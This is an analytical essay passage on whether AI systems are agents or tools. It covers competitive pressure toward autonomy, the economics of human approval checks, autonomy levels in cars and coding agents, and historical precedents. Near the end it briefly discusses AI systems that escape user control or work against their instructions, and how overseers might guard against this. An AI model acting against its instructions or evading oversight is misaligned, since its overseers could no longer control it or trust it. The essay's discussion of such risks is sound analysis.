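In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen developed this into an argument that competition pushes companies to turn tools into agents. People are slow, so a company whose program acts immediately has an advantage over one whose program waits for approval. An agent may also become more capable than a tool, because it can choose which experiments to try and which data to learn from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument based on the tasks customers want done. An instruction such as "send this email" suits a tool, but many customers would rather ask for a result, such as happier clients, and leave the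 steps to the system.

Karnofsky had foreseen part of this objection. Some people had told him developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. He was recommending what to do about these developers, which doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

He had also thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried about advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he no longer believed that the experts had such a strong reason not to worry. This change doesn't mean he thought tool AI was impossible.

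### Whether the middle is emptying

Events since then partly support Yudkowsky and Branwen. In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases by themselves, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. By December 2026 OpenAI was selling such agents. Auto mode also became the default for Claude Code on several plans, another step toward greater autonomy.

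A person's approval is still worthwhile when checking an action costs less than the mistakes it is expected to prevent. Suppose that each check takes a dollar's worth of a shop owner's time, that the agent makes a mistake in 2% of its actions, and that the owner catches three-quarters of the mistakes. Each check has a 1.5% chance of preventing a mistake, so it pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than about $67 (1 ÷ 0.015). It is therefore worth checking large refunds, but not small edits that are easy to undo.

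If a better agent makes mistakes in 0.2% of its actions, the threshold rises to about $667. Better agents therefore make approval less worthwhile, as Branwen's argument implies, but approval can still be worthwhile when a mistake would be very expensive. An owner who clicks "yes" without reading gets no benefit from it.

People keep intermediate designs where mistakes have serious consequences. ExxonMobil limits one of its systems to giving advice about oil-well equipment, although the system could do more. Most airline pilots still fly the manoeuvres selected by TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. Experienced users of Claude Code approve less in advance but still step in, so they still share the work, but in a different way.

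A nuclear false alarm in 1980 shows why people might insist on a middle position. According to Mitchell and colleagues, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The episode is a strong reason to keep a person in control of such decisions, but governments and companies may not always do so.

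Cars provide evidence for both sides. Mercedes withdrew its level 3 option after few customers bought it, which leaves a partial gap between cars that a driver supervises and driverless taxis. But Mercedes moved down to level 2 rather than up to level 4. More than a million people use Tesla's supervised system, in which the car and the driver share the work, so that middle position shows little sign of disappearing.

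If middle positions did disappear, systems would form two clusters on a continuous scale. Adler called this an "apparent" difference in kind, which Economos explains is a difference in degree with a large gap that intermediate cases could fill but don't. Harari's two categories would then describe the products on sale quite well, but the gap would result from cost and competition, and a new product or law could fill it.

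In 2026, AI products do not form two clear clusters. Those in the AI Agent Index range from level 1 to 5, and many change level from one task to the next. The argument that tools become agents seems right for work that is easy to redo and check, such as much of programming. It is much less convincing for medicine, oil wells or weapons, where a mistake can do far more harm than wasting a person's time.

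### A verdict on each part of the claim

It is reasonable to say that tools and agents differ in kind, if this means a superficial difference in Adler's sense. A hammer is clearly a tool and a person is clearly an agent, even though there are cases in between. But no test has revealed one sharp threshold between them, like the boiling point of water. The 2014 finding about automation that helps to choose an action comes closest to a measured threshold, but it concerns people's performance rather than the nature of the machine. A radical difference would need much stronger evidence, perhaps about consciousness, and Harari's claim doesn't rely on that.

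The claim that AI is an agent, not a tool, is too general to be true. Some AI systems, such as a coding agent in auto mode, are agents by most tests that don't require conscious intention. A program that only labels photographs is not an agent by those tests. By Margaryan's stricter standard, none of these systems are agents.

The words "and not a tool" raise a further difficulty, because a system can be both an agent and a tool. A shop owner can give a coding agent a task, limit what it may do and switch it off. The system is an agent because it chooses how to reach a goal, and a tool because the owner uses it for a purpose and controls it. Some of Harari's definitions of a tool allow for both, and others don't. The contrast is clearer when a system escapes its user's control, which is what Harari fears. It would be more accurate to say that some AI systems are agents that people can't safely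 treat as *mere* tools.

Harari's claim that AI is the first technology to make decisions by itself is false if that means acting without approval, because torpedoes and autopilots did so earlier. Even if a machine must also adapt when its actions have new effects, Ashby's homeostat of 1948 would probably qualify. The claim is true only if it is narrowed to say that recent AI agents are the first machines that can take a loosely worded goal in almost any field, work out the steps and carry them out. That is a remarkable change even if earlier machines also made decisions by themselves.

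### Earlier technologies as a guide to AI

Even if AI does break with earlier technologies, we may still be able to learn much about it from the history of printing presses, aircraft or nuclear weapons. Some people infer from the break that we can't, but two things can differ in kind and still share many properties, and experience of one is a guide to the other in those respects. Adler believed that humans differ radically in kind from other animals, but accepted that both have perception, desires and emotions. Doctors who agree with him can still learn from testing a medicine on rats.

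The useful question is therefore which properties of AI have a precedent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, gives a convenient list. It identifies five changes that let agents do more and so increase the risks:

- from tools that observe to tools that act
- from constrained to unconstrained environments
- from low stakes to high stakes
- from a few tasks and places to many
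- from tools that people wrote to tools that AI wrote

People already have plenty of experience with the first three. Thermostats act, homing torpedoes worked in the open sea, and an error in a nuclear warning system could have started a nuclear war. Anyone who plans to have a person supervise an AI agent can learn from the crash of Asiana flight 214, whose pilots missed a change in their autothrottle, and from experiments in which people recovered badly when automation failed. Laws on self-driving cars are a useful precedent for deciding who is responsible when nobody is supervising.

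The range of tasks AI can do has a weaker precedent. Electricity and computers spread through nearly every industry, so they may help predict how long companies will take to reorganise around AI. But an electric motor doesn't decide what to do next when its job changes, and an accident with one motor doesn't suggest that motors everywhere will fail the same way. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so a flaw in it could appear in very different kinds of work at once.

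Earlier technology offers little guidance on tools that AI wrote. Factories have long used machines to make other machines, but people designed them and set the pace. *How are AI agents used?* warns that when coding agents build tools for other agents, the number of human developers no longer limits the number of tools, and people may be unable to oversee them all.

Earlier machines are also a poor guide to systems that work against their instructions. The closest precedents are people who act for others, such as employees, contractors and the mercenaries in Harari's example. Employers have long guarded against people who work against their instructions by requiring two signatures for large payments and having outsiders inspect the accounts. Those methods are a better starting point than the history of the printing press, though they may work less well on AI, since two copies of one model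 could share the same fault.
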